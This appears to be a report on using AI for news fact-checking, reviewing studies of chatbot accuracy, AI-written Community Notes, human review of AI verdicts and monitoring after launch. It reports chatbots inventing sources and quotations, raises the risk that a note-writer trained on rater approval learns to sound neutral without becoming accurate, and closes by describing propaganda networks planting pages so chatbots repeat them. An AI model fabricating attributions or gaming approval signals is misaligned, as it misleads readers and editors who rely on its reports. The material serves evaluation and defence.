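After scoring, the same raters can be told which text is the source and record whether the output keeps the same speaker, conditions, dates, population and numbers, and whether it adds anything. An editor should then individually read every output with a large shift or a lost speaker, because dropping "allegedly" from a report of a murder charge does far more harm than dropping "probably" from a weather forecast.

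## The record in public use: news assistants and AI-written notes

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents worldwide used chatbots for news, up three percentage points in a year, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). Among those under 35, 16% did.

The evidence on AI in public use seems contradictory. Journalists who graded chatbots' answers about the news found serious faults in almost half of them. But on X, users of differing political views rated AI-written corrections as more helpful than those written by people.

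### Thirty questions in 14 languages

The bad result comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, using default settings.

The organisers started from questions that audiences had typed into search engines, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They chose the 30 that the most broadcasters had covered, so that the assistants would have material to find. They did not choose questions to trick the assistants. Each prompt began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks during the test.

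Then 271 journalists at the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions a reader might attribute to the broadcaster. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and as minor otherwise. An answer with no direct link to a source automatically had a significant sourcing problem. A project team at each broadcaster rechecked every problem a journalist had marked as significant.

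The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Significant problems were most common in sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The table gives the share of each assistant's answers with a significant problem. Its facts column leaves out misquotations, which the journalists graded separately. Including them brings the overall share of answers with significant accuracy problems to 20%.

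| Assistant | Any kind | Sourcing | Facts | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst total but the fewest factual errors. Without it, the overall figure of 45% would be about 34%. Its main problem was sourcing. It gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and 54% made claims such as "according to Radio France" while linking to a different organisation or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU suspects that Gemini sometimes responded to the instruction to use a broadcaster's sources by adding the broadcaster's name without using its articles. People seldom phrase their questions that way, so Gemini's sourcing may be better in ordinary use. Still, inventing a source to satisfy the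 user is a serious failure of honesty.

Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. In late May 2025, Copilot said in one response that Francis was the current pope and that he had died on 21 April. Other answers used correct figures misleadingly. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or about 11%. According to the source it cited, researchers had been able to study only 29 of the 219 events, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%.

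When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about the subject on GPB's website and wrongly concluded that, according to GPB, he had not. A fact-checker would have answered "not enough information".

Assistants had much more trouble with harder questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants did worst on changing stories, complicated timelines and disputed opinions, which make up much of the news. They refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), a count that includes local questions some broadcasters added. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation when a good reporter would have said that nobody knew yet.

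### Progress since the BBC's first test

The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024, so its own results from the two rounds can be compared. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Answers that presented opinion as fact fell from 12% to 3%, and those missing important context fell from 22% to 13%. Significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

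Two differences between the rounds make the trend harder to interpret. The BBC used business or paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round, and the free versions used six months later did better. But coordinating 22 broadcasters for the second round meant settling the questions further in advance, so fewer concerned developing stories, which probably made the test easier.

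### Objections to the study

One objection is that the broadcasters were grading a competitor. Assistants may take readers away from their websites, and the EBU used the results to call for more prominence for its members' journalism and stricter accountability. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism among the four, but the journalists still knew they were grading AI.

The journalists grading the answers also seem to have applied different standards. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each broadcaster graded about 120 answers to the main questions, so if the underlying rate had been 45% everywhere, their results would usually have fallen between about 36% and 54%. The assistants may be worse in some languages, but the EBU accepts that differences in grading probably contributed too. It gives no figure for how often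 two journalists agreed when grading the same answer.

I would not dismiss the findings on these grounds, though.

Anyone can confirm that Francis was no longer pope, or that a quotation does not appear in the cited article. The journalists' interests matter more for judgements about tone and context than for errors like these.

The lack of a human baseline is a bigger gap. No one graded the broadcasters' own articles by the same rules, or mixed in journalists' answers to the same questions. Journalists would not have scored perfectly either, since Belem and colleagues found that they also change how certain findings sound when they report them. The 45% figure therefore shows that assistants often fail a professional standard, but not how much worse off their users are than people who skim a few headlines.

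The products have also changed since the study, which tested ChatGPT running GPT-4o and Gemini running 2.5 Flash. OpenAI had already replaced ChatGPT's default model by the time the results came out. The 45% is therefore a poor estimate of how often today's assistants fail. In its press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, and it published a toolkit describing good and bad answers. But it still relied on the 2025 figures when it called for stronger AI rules at a United Nations event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

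### Before and after the fact-check

Full Fact has tested newer models on a harder task. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, once just before publishing their own article and again afterwards. In August 2026, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 in answers given before publication and six in answers given after it.

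Grok made many of the worst mistakes. It identified a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as a fire in Tel Aviv during Iran's missile attacks on Israel, and did the same with a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. ChatGPT also placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv, adding a street name, a date and the Israeli outlet that had supposedly posted the footage first. Assistants also called real footage fake, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro said that footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

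Several models often failed on the same claim. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 errors from before publication, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11, Gemini 2.5 Pro in ten, ChatGPT in nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven. These counts can't be turned into error rates, because Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked. They are also weak evidence about written claims, since 27 of the 33 errors concerned pictures or videos.

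Publishing a fact-check often helped. Every model that had treated a fake picture of a Ryanair window as real corrected its answer afterwards, and Grok cited Full Fact when it changed its answer about a fake image of burning ambulances. But five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones. Grok made the sixth, a new error, while correcting a quotation it had invented from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. It claimed that he was not the mayor.

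The corrections are consistent with the PolitiFact test, in which models did far better once they could look up a professional fact-checker's verdict. But someone who asks about a video in the first hours gets an answer before a fact-check exists, and has no particular reason to ask again the next day.

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used their developer interfaces, which may behave differently from the public chatbots. Google also called the Gemini models out of date and said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. That defence is weaker than it sounds, because Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the chatbot could already find published fact-checks.

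OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files themselves. This could explain why a model failed to recognise a fire in Glasgow, but it doesn't excuse the street name, because a model that can't open a video should report that.

The evidence is more favourable for other kinds of falsehood. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* that chatbots mostly debunked the false stories in a test by NPR and NewsGuard. A single answer may also be unrepresentative, so the benchmark behind Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* repeats its questions.

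### How Community Notes chooses what to show

The best field evidence in favour of AI fact-checking comes from Community Notes on X. Volunteers propose the notes and rate them "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0).

Simple averaging would let the larger political camp decide. To find notes that appeal to both camps, X uses a bridging algorithm. At its core is a prediction of how each person will rate each note:

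predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings. It infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, and on X these closely match the divide between left and right. If a note's ratings split along that divide, the slant term accounts for the split and the helpfulness term captures the remaining support. X shows the note if its helpfulness score is high enough.

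For example, suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. Note A seems helpful to 90% of the left and 30% of the right, and note B to 65% of each. Note A would win a simple vote by 78% to 65%. Suppose also that the left has a viewpoint of −1 and the right +1, leaving out the average and generosity terms for simplicity. Note A's ratings then fit a helpfulness of 0.60 and a slant of −0.30, because 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90 on the left and 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 on the right. Note B's ratings fit a helpfulness of 0.65 and no slant, so the algorithm ranks it higher.

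The algorithm also pulls each note's helpfulness score towards zero, and it takes many ratings to overcome the pull. This prevents a few enthusiastic raters from getting a note shown, but it also puts late notes at a disadvantage because they collect fewer ratings.

### 1,614 AI notes on X

X has let outside developers run AI note writers since September 2025. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built one and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. X supplied posts that users had flagged as potentially misleading. A Grok model searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5 mini decided whether the post needed a note. It wrote no note for 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and none for another 6.9% because the evidence was insufficient. Otherwise it wrote a note, which then went through automatic checks for broken links, length and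 opinionated wording.

The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. X labels AI notes, so the raters could tell which notes were written by AI.

On average, left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all marked a larger share of the AI notes than of the human notes as helpful. Li and Bakker also estimated the AI notes' advantage with a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual raters and notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the advantage was about 0.10 among neutral raters, nearly the same among left-leaning raters, and only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. The AI notes therefore did at least as well as human notes with each group, but clearly better only with neutral and left-leaning raters.

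Yet X showed only 13.07% of the AI notes to the public, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of the gap. The AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write notes at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51. If the algorithm's pull towards zero were equivalent to ten ratings, for example, the AI note would keep 69% of its full score and the human note 84%.

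To remove this handicap, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. Slightly more of them would have qualified for display (2.40% against 1.89%), but that difference could be chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining comparisons. The advantage is real but modest, and some raters may have judged the second note by what they had learned from the first.

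### Why helpful does not mean accurate

Raters preferred the AI notes to the human ones, and the reasons they attached to their ratings suggest why. Good sources were cited in 58% of favourable ratings for AI notes, compared with 51% for human notes. Among raters with reservations, 15% called the AI notes argumentative or biased, compared with 22% for the human notes. But the AI notes didn't seem more accurate, since 24.0% of those raters called them incorrect and 22.6% called the human notes incorrect, a difference small enough to be chance.

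Even the "incorrect" label is only the raters' opinion. Raters don't have to open the sources, and nobody checked the notes against professional verdicts. If a note confirms the minister's 3% from official figures, supporters and opponents may both find it neutral and well sourced without noticing that it confuses the headcount with the rate. The bridging algorithm protects against partisan notes, but not against a mistake both sides share. It can also hide an accurate note that one side refuses to accept.

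Agreement across political lines may still be a useful sign of accuracy. In a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, 97% of the Community Notes examined about COVID-19 vaccines were rated entirely accurate. This result is reassuring, but the study covers one well-documented subject and predates X's AI writers.

The AI writer's most distinctive weakness was missing the point of a post. Raters with reservations about a note said it was not needed in 26% of cases for human notes and 37% for AI notes, often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion. The AI's advantage over human writers was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which is consistent with the trouble chatbots had with fake images in Full Fact's test.

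### When AI writes half the notes

AI now writes a large share of the notes that X users see. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the biggest AI writer, which the paper's own team at X runs. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed to the public, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. The daily number of notes shown rose by 86% in the year after X allowed AI writers, though other changes to the platform may have contributed.

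The larger system has partly solved the problem of lateness. X gives successful writers access to posts with weaker signs of being misleading, and some of these reach the writers within minutes of being posted. On posts where the system and another writer both proposed notes that stayed up, the system's note came first 60% of the time. But half of the posts in the largest feed were more than three hours old when they arrived.

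During June, the system proposed no note for nearly 99% of the 682,889 posts it received through that feed. A first model kept the 116,649 posts most likely to earn a public note, and the writing models drafted notes for 76,787 posts. After further checks, the system proposed notes on 8,981 of them, and 946 of those posts ended up with a note on public display.

One of the checks addresses the kind of error Grok made about the Glasgow fire. If a draft says a picture or video is out of context, the system compares screenshots of the post and the cited source, and requires an exact match. Grok answered Full Fact's questions without any such check, so the same family of models may be much safer inside a well-designed pipeline.

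Most of the selection, however, is for raters' approval. Miller and colleagues trained one writing model on notes that people had found helpful, and another model rejects drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. A third deletes published notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Raters' approval is therefore both the system's training target and the measure of its success. A model trained this way could learn to sound neutral and cite familiar outlets without becoming more accurate, and it might avoid true corrections that one side dislikes. The paper reports no independent measure of accuracy that would show whether this has happened.

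Relying on one writer is also risky, because a flaw in this system could affect half of the notes on display, whereas different people make different mistakes. But 42% of the posts with a public note had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. In some cases, perhaps nobody else would have written one, and the AI gave readers a correction they would otherwise have missed. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the system's code, so outside researchers could check a sample for accuracy.

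### Why the results differ

Output length explains some of the gap between the EBU's result and the one on X. The AI notes in Li and Bakker's study averaged 36 words and each corrected a single post, whereas an assistant may write several paragraphs. One serious fault also counted against the assistant's whole answer. If each sentence independently had a 5% chance of a serious fault, about 10% of two-sentence notes would have one, as would about 40% of ten-sentence answers.

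The choice of questions also matters. Full Fact asked about claims its reporters had found worth checking, before they had published their findings, so it concentrated on cases where a model was likely to struggle. The EBU used popular questions its members had already covered. Li and Bakker's system worked on posts that users had flagged, many of which repeated health myths or conspiracy theories that reliable sources had already dealt with.

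The note writers could also decline to write a note. Li and Bakker's system skipped 36% of posts, and raters then kept about 87% of the notes it did write from public display. The assistants in the EBU study answered 99.5% of the questions, and every answer would have gone straight to a reader. An assistant that declined to give a death toll while the official figures were still changing would probably have scored better with the journalists, although some users would have found it less helpful.

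Finally, the EBU's journalists compared answers with their sources, which could take hours for a single answer, while X's raters decided whether a note was helpful, which could take seconds. In a fair comparison, the EBU's journalists would grade a random sample of the AI notes that X has shown to the public, mixed with human notes, without knowing who wrote each one. Until someone does this, the results from X are good evidence that AI can write corrections people accept, but only weak evidence that those corrections are true.

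## Placing the human check: whether editors and readers catch the errors

X leaves the final check on its notes to volunteer raters, and most newsrooms leave theirs to an editor. All four newsrooms in *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of Norway's 2025 election coverage, required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication. Managers trusted their journalists to read it critically, but managers at Dagbladet and VG also said their organisations would have to tolerate more mistakes. Experiments suggest that people catch some of an AI's errors but miss many, and that how many they catch depends a lot on whether they see its answer before forming their own.

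### Readers

When a chatbot answers the public directly, the reader is the only check. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, while others also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 or by people. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points when participants had to view them, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

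ChatGPT had called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. But it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four false and was unsure about the other 13. The human fact-checks helped mainly by persuading people to believe true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely did. Belief fell by nearly 13 points when ChatGPT called a true headline false, and rose by 9 points when it was unsure about a false one, though only two headlines fell into that group. Its unsure answers often began with "It is possible that", which a reader could easily take as mild support, so an honest abstention needs careful wording.

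Later chatbots help readers more, largely because they are right more often. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans rate their trust in headlines on a five-point scale, discuss each headline with a chatbot, and rate it again. Both chatbots used GPT-5.1 with web search, but one was configured to lean left and the other to lean right in sources and tone. Between 80% and 91% of the verdicts were correct, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline. The table shows the average change in trust in each of the two experiments.

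| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.78 and −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 and −1.02 | +0.45 and +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 and +0.19 | −0.49 and −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it, so readers were a very weak check on such errors. They resisted wrong verdicts on false headlines somewhat better. If we exclude "unverifiable" verdicts, these figures imply that a chatbot raises average trust in true headlines if it is right at least about half the time. GPT-5.1 easily met that standard, but ChatGPT 3.5 labeled true headlines false more often than it labeled them true.

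Participants' trust in the headlines generally moved with the chatbot's verdict, even when they disagreed with its political leaning. The main exception was in the first experiment, where participants were less persuaded when a chatbot that seemed politically distant from them confirmed a true headline that suited the other side. Neither experiment had a group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change in trust may have come from thinking about the headlines again.

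The most encouraging result comes from *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), a set of trials by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,858 people in Britain. In the first trial, participants researched political topics such as immigration and climate change, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost the same amount, and the chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the search users. In further trials, telling GPT-4o to flatter people's existing views or argue for one side made no measurable difference.

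These were older models without web search, but they had probably learned a lot about the topics, which had been in the news for years. The finding supports using chatbots for background on a familiar issue. It is much weaker evidence for using them in the first hours after an attack or a fire, when many of the errors Full Fact found occurred.

### Reviewers who see the AI's answer first

An editor has more reason than a reader to doubt an AI's verdict, but a convincing explanation can still do harm. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 online workers claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some workers saw only the claim, some also saw Wikipedia passages, and some saw ChatGPT's explanation of its verdict. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

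| What people saw | Right overall | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People took one minute per claim with ChatGPT's explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. They often said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. Accepting every ChatGPT verdict would have given 78% accuracy, slightly better than these reviewers achieved. Showing arguments for both sides, or adding the passages to the explanation, reduced over-reliance on ChatGPT but gave no better overall accuracy than the passages alone.

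Sources seem to help more than explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But sources only help if people read them, and in earlier studies only 10% to 28% clicked on links. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) put two evidence documents on the same screen as the verdict, one click away, and 64% of the 208 participants opened both for every claim.

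Even then, participants accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts. They declined to use 27% of the correct ones and asked for more research instead. Written explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence, but did not clearly change how many wrong verdicts they accepted. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants trusted a passage more because it contained statistics. People could trust the minister's ambiguous 3% for the same reason.

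Correcting an error also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Editors will probably let more errors through if they can accept an AI verdict with one click but must write a reason to reject it.

People can also trust an AI too little. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 decisions in ten datasets, including judgements of news headlines and medical images. When people disagreed with the AI's advice, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. This is compatible with the study by Si and colleagues, where many participants knew nothing about the topic and so had no judgement of their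 own to defend. Journalists can be in the same position. Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, found that student and professional journalists accepted flawed AI suggestions when turning articles into short videos, a skill that was new to them.

### Reviewing a whole draft

A fact-checking article has to explain why the evidence leads to the verdict, which gives the reviewer more to check. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (Sahnan, Corney and colleagues, 2026) presents Qraft, a system built to write these articles. A fact-checker supplies the claim, the verdict and the evidence. One AI agent plans the article, a second writes it, and a third questions the writer and suggests edits.

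Professional fact-checkers rated articles about 12 climate claims without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale for publishability, articles by experts averaged 4.83, Qraft's averaged 3.25, and those from a single prompt to GPT-4o mini averaged 3.16. Qraft's facts were mostly relevant, but it often failed to build an argument from them. One draft stated how much carbon dioxide burning fossil fuels releases without explaining how this showed that much of the gas in the atmosphere is not natural.

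The fact-checkers said that a complete draft saved them little time, because they would have to check every argument against its source. They thought a system that let them guide each step would be more useful. Models newer than the GPT-4o family that Qraft uses may write better drafts, but better prose alone won't make the checking faster. A second AI model may not adequately replace the human reviewer. An AI judge scored Qraft's presentation of evidence at 4.56, while the professionals scored it at 3.45, though they rated a different set of articles.

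### Invented quotations that reached print

Newsroom mistakes show how review fails, but not how often, because the public record includes only errors that somebody noticed. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article whose quotations an AI tool had made up. The site acknowledged in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that it had warned about over-reliance on AI for years and had a written policy. According to Tobitt, the reporter covered AI, was ill at the time, and had used AI tools to try to extract exact quotations from a blog post. He did not check the results against the post before using them.

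Three months later, the Danish newspaper Berlingske removed seven paragraphs that contained invented quotations and experts. The journalist had wanted an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier Berlingske article, but the tool never received that article. An honest tool would have reported that the article was missing.

Experienced editors can make these errors too. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor and chief executive, published AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 posts on his journalism blog, according to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), written by one of the people he misquoted. He had worked from AI summaries of reports, "trusting they were accurate". A freelance journalist discovered the problem. A reader also helped in the Poilievre case by publicly questioning the quotation the day after publication.

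An invented quotation can read as naturally as a real one, so an editor who sees only the finished article may not suspect it, and someone has to check the source. Software could do much of this work by searching for each quotation in the original document or transcript and flagging any it cannot find. This check would be easy to run and would probably have caught all of these cases, but it would miss a bad paraphrase or a real quotation attributed to the wrong person.

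Many AI errors may be reaching readers. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 through an AI detector, which flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. Of the articles labelled AI-generated, 41% contained hallucinations, 8.2 times the rate for those labelled human-written. The detector can make mistakes, and nobody knows how many of the flagged articles an editor had reviewed. AI use was more common at small papers, which may have fewer editors to catch errors.

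### What each kind of review lets through

Suppose a system gives 1,000 verdicts and 100 are wrong. Reviewers see each verdict beside its evidence and, like the participants in Warren and colleagues' study, miss 36% of the wrong verdicts and send back 27% of the correct ones. Suppose also that the quarter of verdicts with the lowest confidence contains 40% of the errors, as for the overconfident checker in the earlier worked example. The hours below are based on five minutes per verdict and exclude further research on verdicts sent back.

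| What people review | Hours | Errors caught | Errors published | Correct verdicts sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83 | 64 | 36 | 243 |
| The lowest-confidence quarter | 21 | 26 | 74 | 57 |
| A random tenth | 8 | 6 | 94 | 24 |

Editors who review everything catch the most errors but still publish the most convincing ones. The real catch rate could be higher, since professionals may be better at this than online workers. It could also be lower, because an editor who has approved dozens of correct verdicts in a row has more reason to stop looking closely than Warren's participants, who judged only eight claims and saw wrong verdicts on half of them.

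Reviewing only low-confidence verdicts catches more errors, about 1.2 per hour compared with 0.8. But nobody reviews the confident mistakes, so the newsroom may never learn that the confidence scores are unreliable.

Checking a random sample of verdicts catches few errors, but it is the easiest way to estimate how many there are. Finding ten errors in 100 verdicts would suggest a true rate between about 5% and 18%. But if the reviewers miss four of the ten, the newsroom will believe the rate is 6%. Reviewers should therefore research each claim themselves before they see the AI's verdict.

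Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict leaves them no AI judgment to defer to. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, this helped with the claims ChatGPT got wrong, but it took longer and led to more mistakes on the claims it got right. Reviewers also depend on the system's search. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) points out that checking what an AI returns cannot reveal a relevant source it never retrieved. It also warns against holding journalists responsible for AI output without giving them the time and control to check it.

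Berger and colleagues recommend having a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Suppose the AI and both editors are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. Of 1,000 claims, the first editor and the AI will agree on a wrong answer for ten and disagree on 180. The second editor will get 18 of those 180 wrong, so the newsroom will publish 28 errors.

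In practice, AI and human mistakes are related, because a claim that misleads an AI often misleads people too. Across the ten datasets, this method was still about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. But when the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than giving advice. It therefore suits subjects on which the AI has a good record and is a poor choice for breaking news.

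Separate judgements should appeal to fact-checkers. In interviews for *Show Me the Work* (2025), some said they already reach verdicts through peer review and collective decisions. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), by contrast, 13 of 22 participants wanted the AI to make an initial assessment and a person to decide. The AI got 44 of 45 verdicts on verified claims right, so participants had little experience of its errors.

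A newsroom with limited time could have editors make separate judgements on claims that might seriously harm someone, give low-confidence verdicts an ordinary review, and check a small random sample of the rest. The operator of a chatbot that answers readers directly can only check a sample of the answers after readers have received them.

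## Keeping it honest after launch: updates, planted sources and slant

If an editor tests a chatbot's answers in March, the results may no longer hold by June. The developer may have replaced the model, new pages may have entered the chatbot's search results, or the facts may have changed, and the newsroom may not be told. Each kind of change tends to leave its own pattern in the answers, so a newsroom that keeps asking the same questions can often tell what has gone wrong.

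### The same questions every day

Full Fact's benchmark works this way. For ten weeks in 2026, its fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading AI models the same questions every day. For the first report, published that autumn, Full Fact graded several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support, and the graders applied five criteria:

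| Criterion | What an answer needs |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate claims, nothing invented, a fair account of the evidence |
| Transparency | Good sources, open doubt and limits, facts kept apart from opinion |
| Timeliness | Current information, and a warning if it may be out of date |
| Consistency | Materially the same content on other days and for other wordings |
| Civic responsibility | Balance on democratic questions, without spreading misinformation |

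The models answered many of the questions reliably and accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods that surround the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated information as current, or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Quoting the English prescription charge, for example, would mislead a patient in Wales, where prescriptions are free. The models also varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources. In a handful of cases they were clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

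Daily tests matter because a single test can easily miss an intermittent error. If a model gets a question wrong on one day in ten, a single test will miss the error 90% of the time. A week of daily tests would still miss it 48% of the time, but ten weeks would miss it less than 0.1% of the time, if each day's answer is independent of the others. Someone who asks on a day when the model is wrong sees no sign that it gave a different answer the day before.

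Full Fact's 22 questions are too few to estimate how often a chatbot is wrong about the news. Full Fact published them with its own benchmark answers, so anyone can check the grading, but a chatbot can also find the answers by searching the web. Better scores on the same questions next year would therefore be weaker evidence of accuracy than good scores on new questions.

Britain's Open Data Institute (ODI) found similar instability with questions about government services, such as what capital gains tax is. The quality of every model's answers varied greatly, with a "long tail" of unreliable ones. When the researchers gave the models examples to follow, the answers became shorter and less accurate. A newsroom might add examples to its prompt to get tidier answers, so it should treat any change to the prompt as an update and retest the system.

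### Stale facts and silent updates

A stale model is right until the facts change and then wrong every day, whereas an unstable model is wrong only on some days. Suppose the statistical office in the minister's example revises the number of unemployed from 1.94 million to 1.97 million on 1 March. The fall from 2.00 million is now 1.5%, so the minister's 3% is twice the true figure. A checker that still calls the claim correct on 2 March is now wrong, even though the checker itself hasn't changed. The newsroom also has to update its answer key, or it will mark the stale verdict right.

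The consumer organisation Which? found typical examples of outdated answers when it tested chatbots on British money questions. Asked about tracing lost pensions, ChatGPT recommended the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Copilot and Google's AI summaries quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. Both products can search the web, but searching doesn't help if the system uses an old page. Old pages about a tax rate may outnumber new ones for years, and often nothing in their wording shows that the rate has expired.

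When a provider switches to a new model, many answers change on the same date, including answers to questions whose facts have stayed the same. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* notes that AI companies regularly adjust their models and guardrails, and that a user's subscription, location, language and earlier conversations can all affect the result. In the trial it began in February, Full Fact used ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 without specifying an exact model, which allows the provider to change the model between two tests.

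A newsroom that builds its own tool can often ask the provider for a version of the model that won't change. The search results behind it will still change every day, the model's stored knowledge will get older, and the provider will eventually retire that version. Using a fixed version is still worthwhile because the newsroom can test the replacement before switching.

### How planted sources reach a model

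Some of the new pages in a chatbot's search results are planted. A propaganda network invents a story and publishes it on many websites, often under names that sound like local newspapers. The sites don't need human readers, because when someone asks a chatbot about the story, its search tool looks for pages that match. Reputable outlets have usually published nothing about an invented event, so the planted pages may be the best match. The model may then treat the agreement between several pages as confirmation, although one author wrote them all.

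The same pages can also enter a model's training data. This takes longer, but the falsehood may then stay in the model until the developer trains a new version. A newsroom can tell whether a false answer came from search or training data by asking again with the search tool switched off. If the false answer disappears, it came from search.

*Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) describes an early NewsGuard audit of how ten chatbots handled false claims from a network of 167 websites, some posing as local news outlets. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow, created the network. The chatbots repeated its false claims in about 32% of 570 responses and cited the fake local papers as authorities. The network was already publicly known, because a newspaper had run a front-page story about it the month before.

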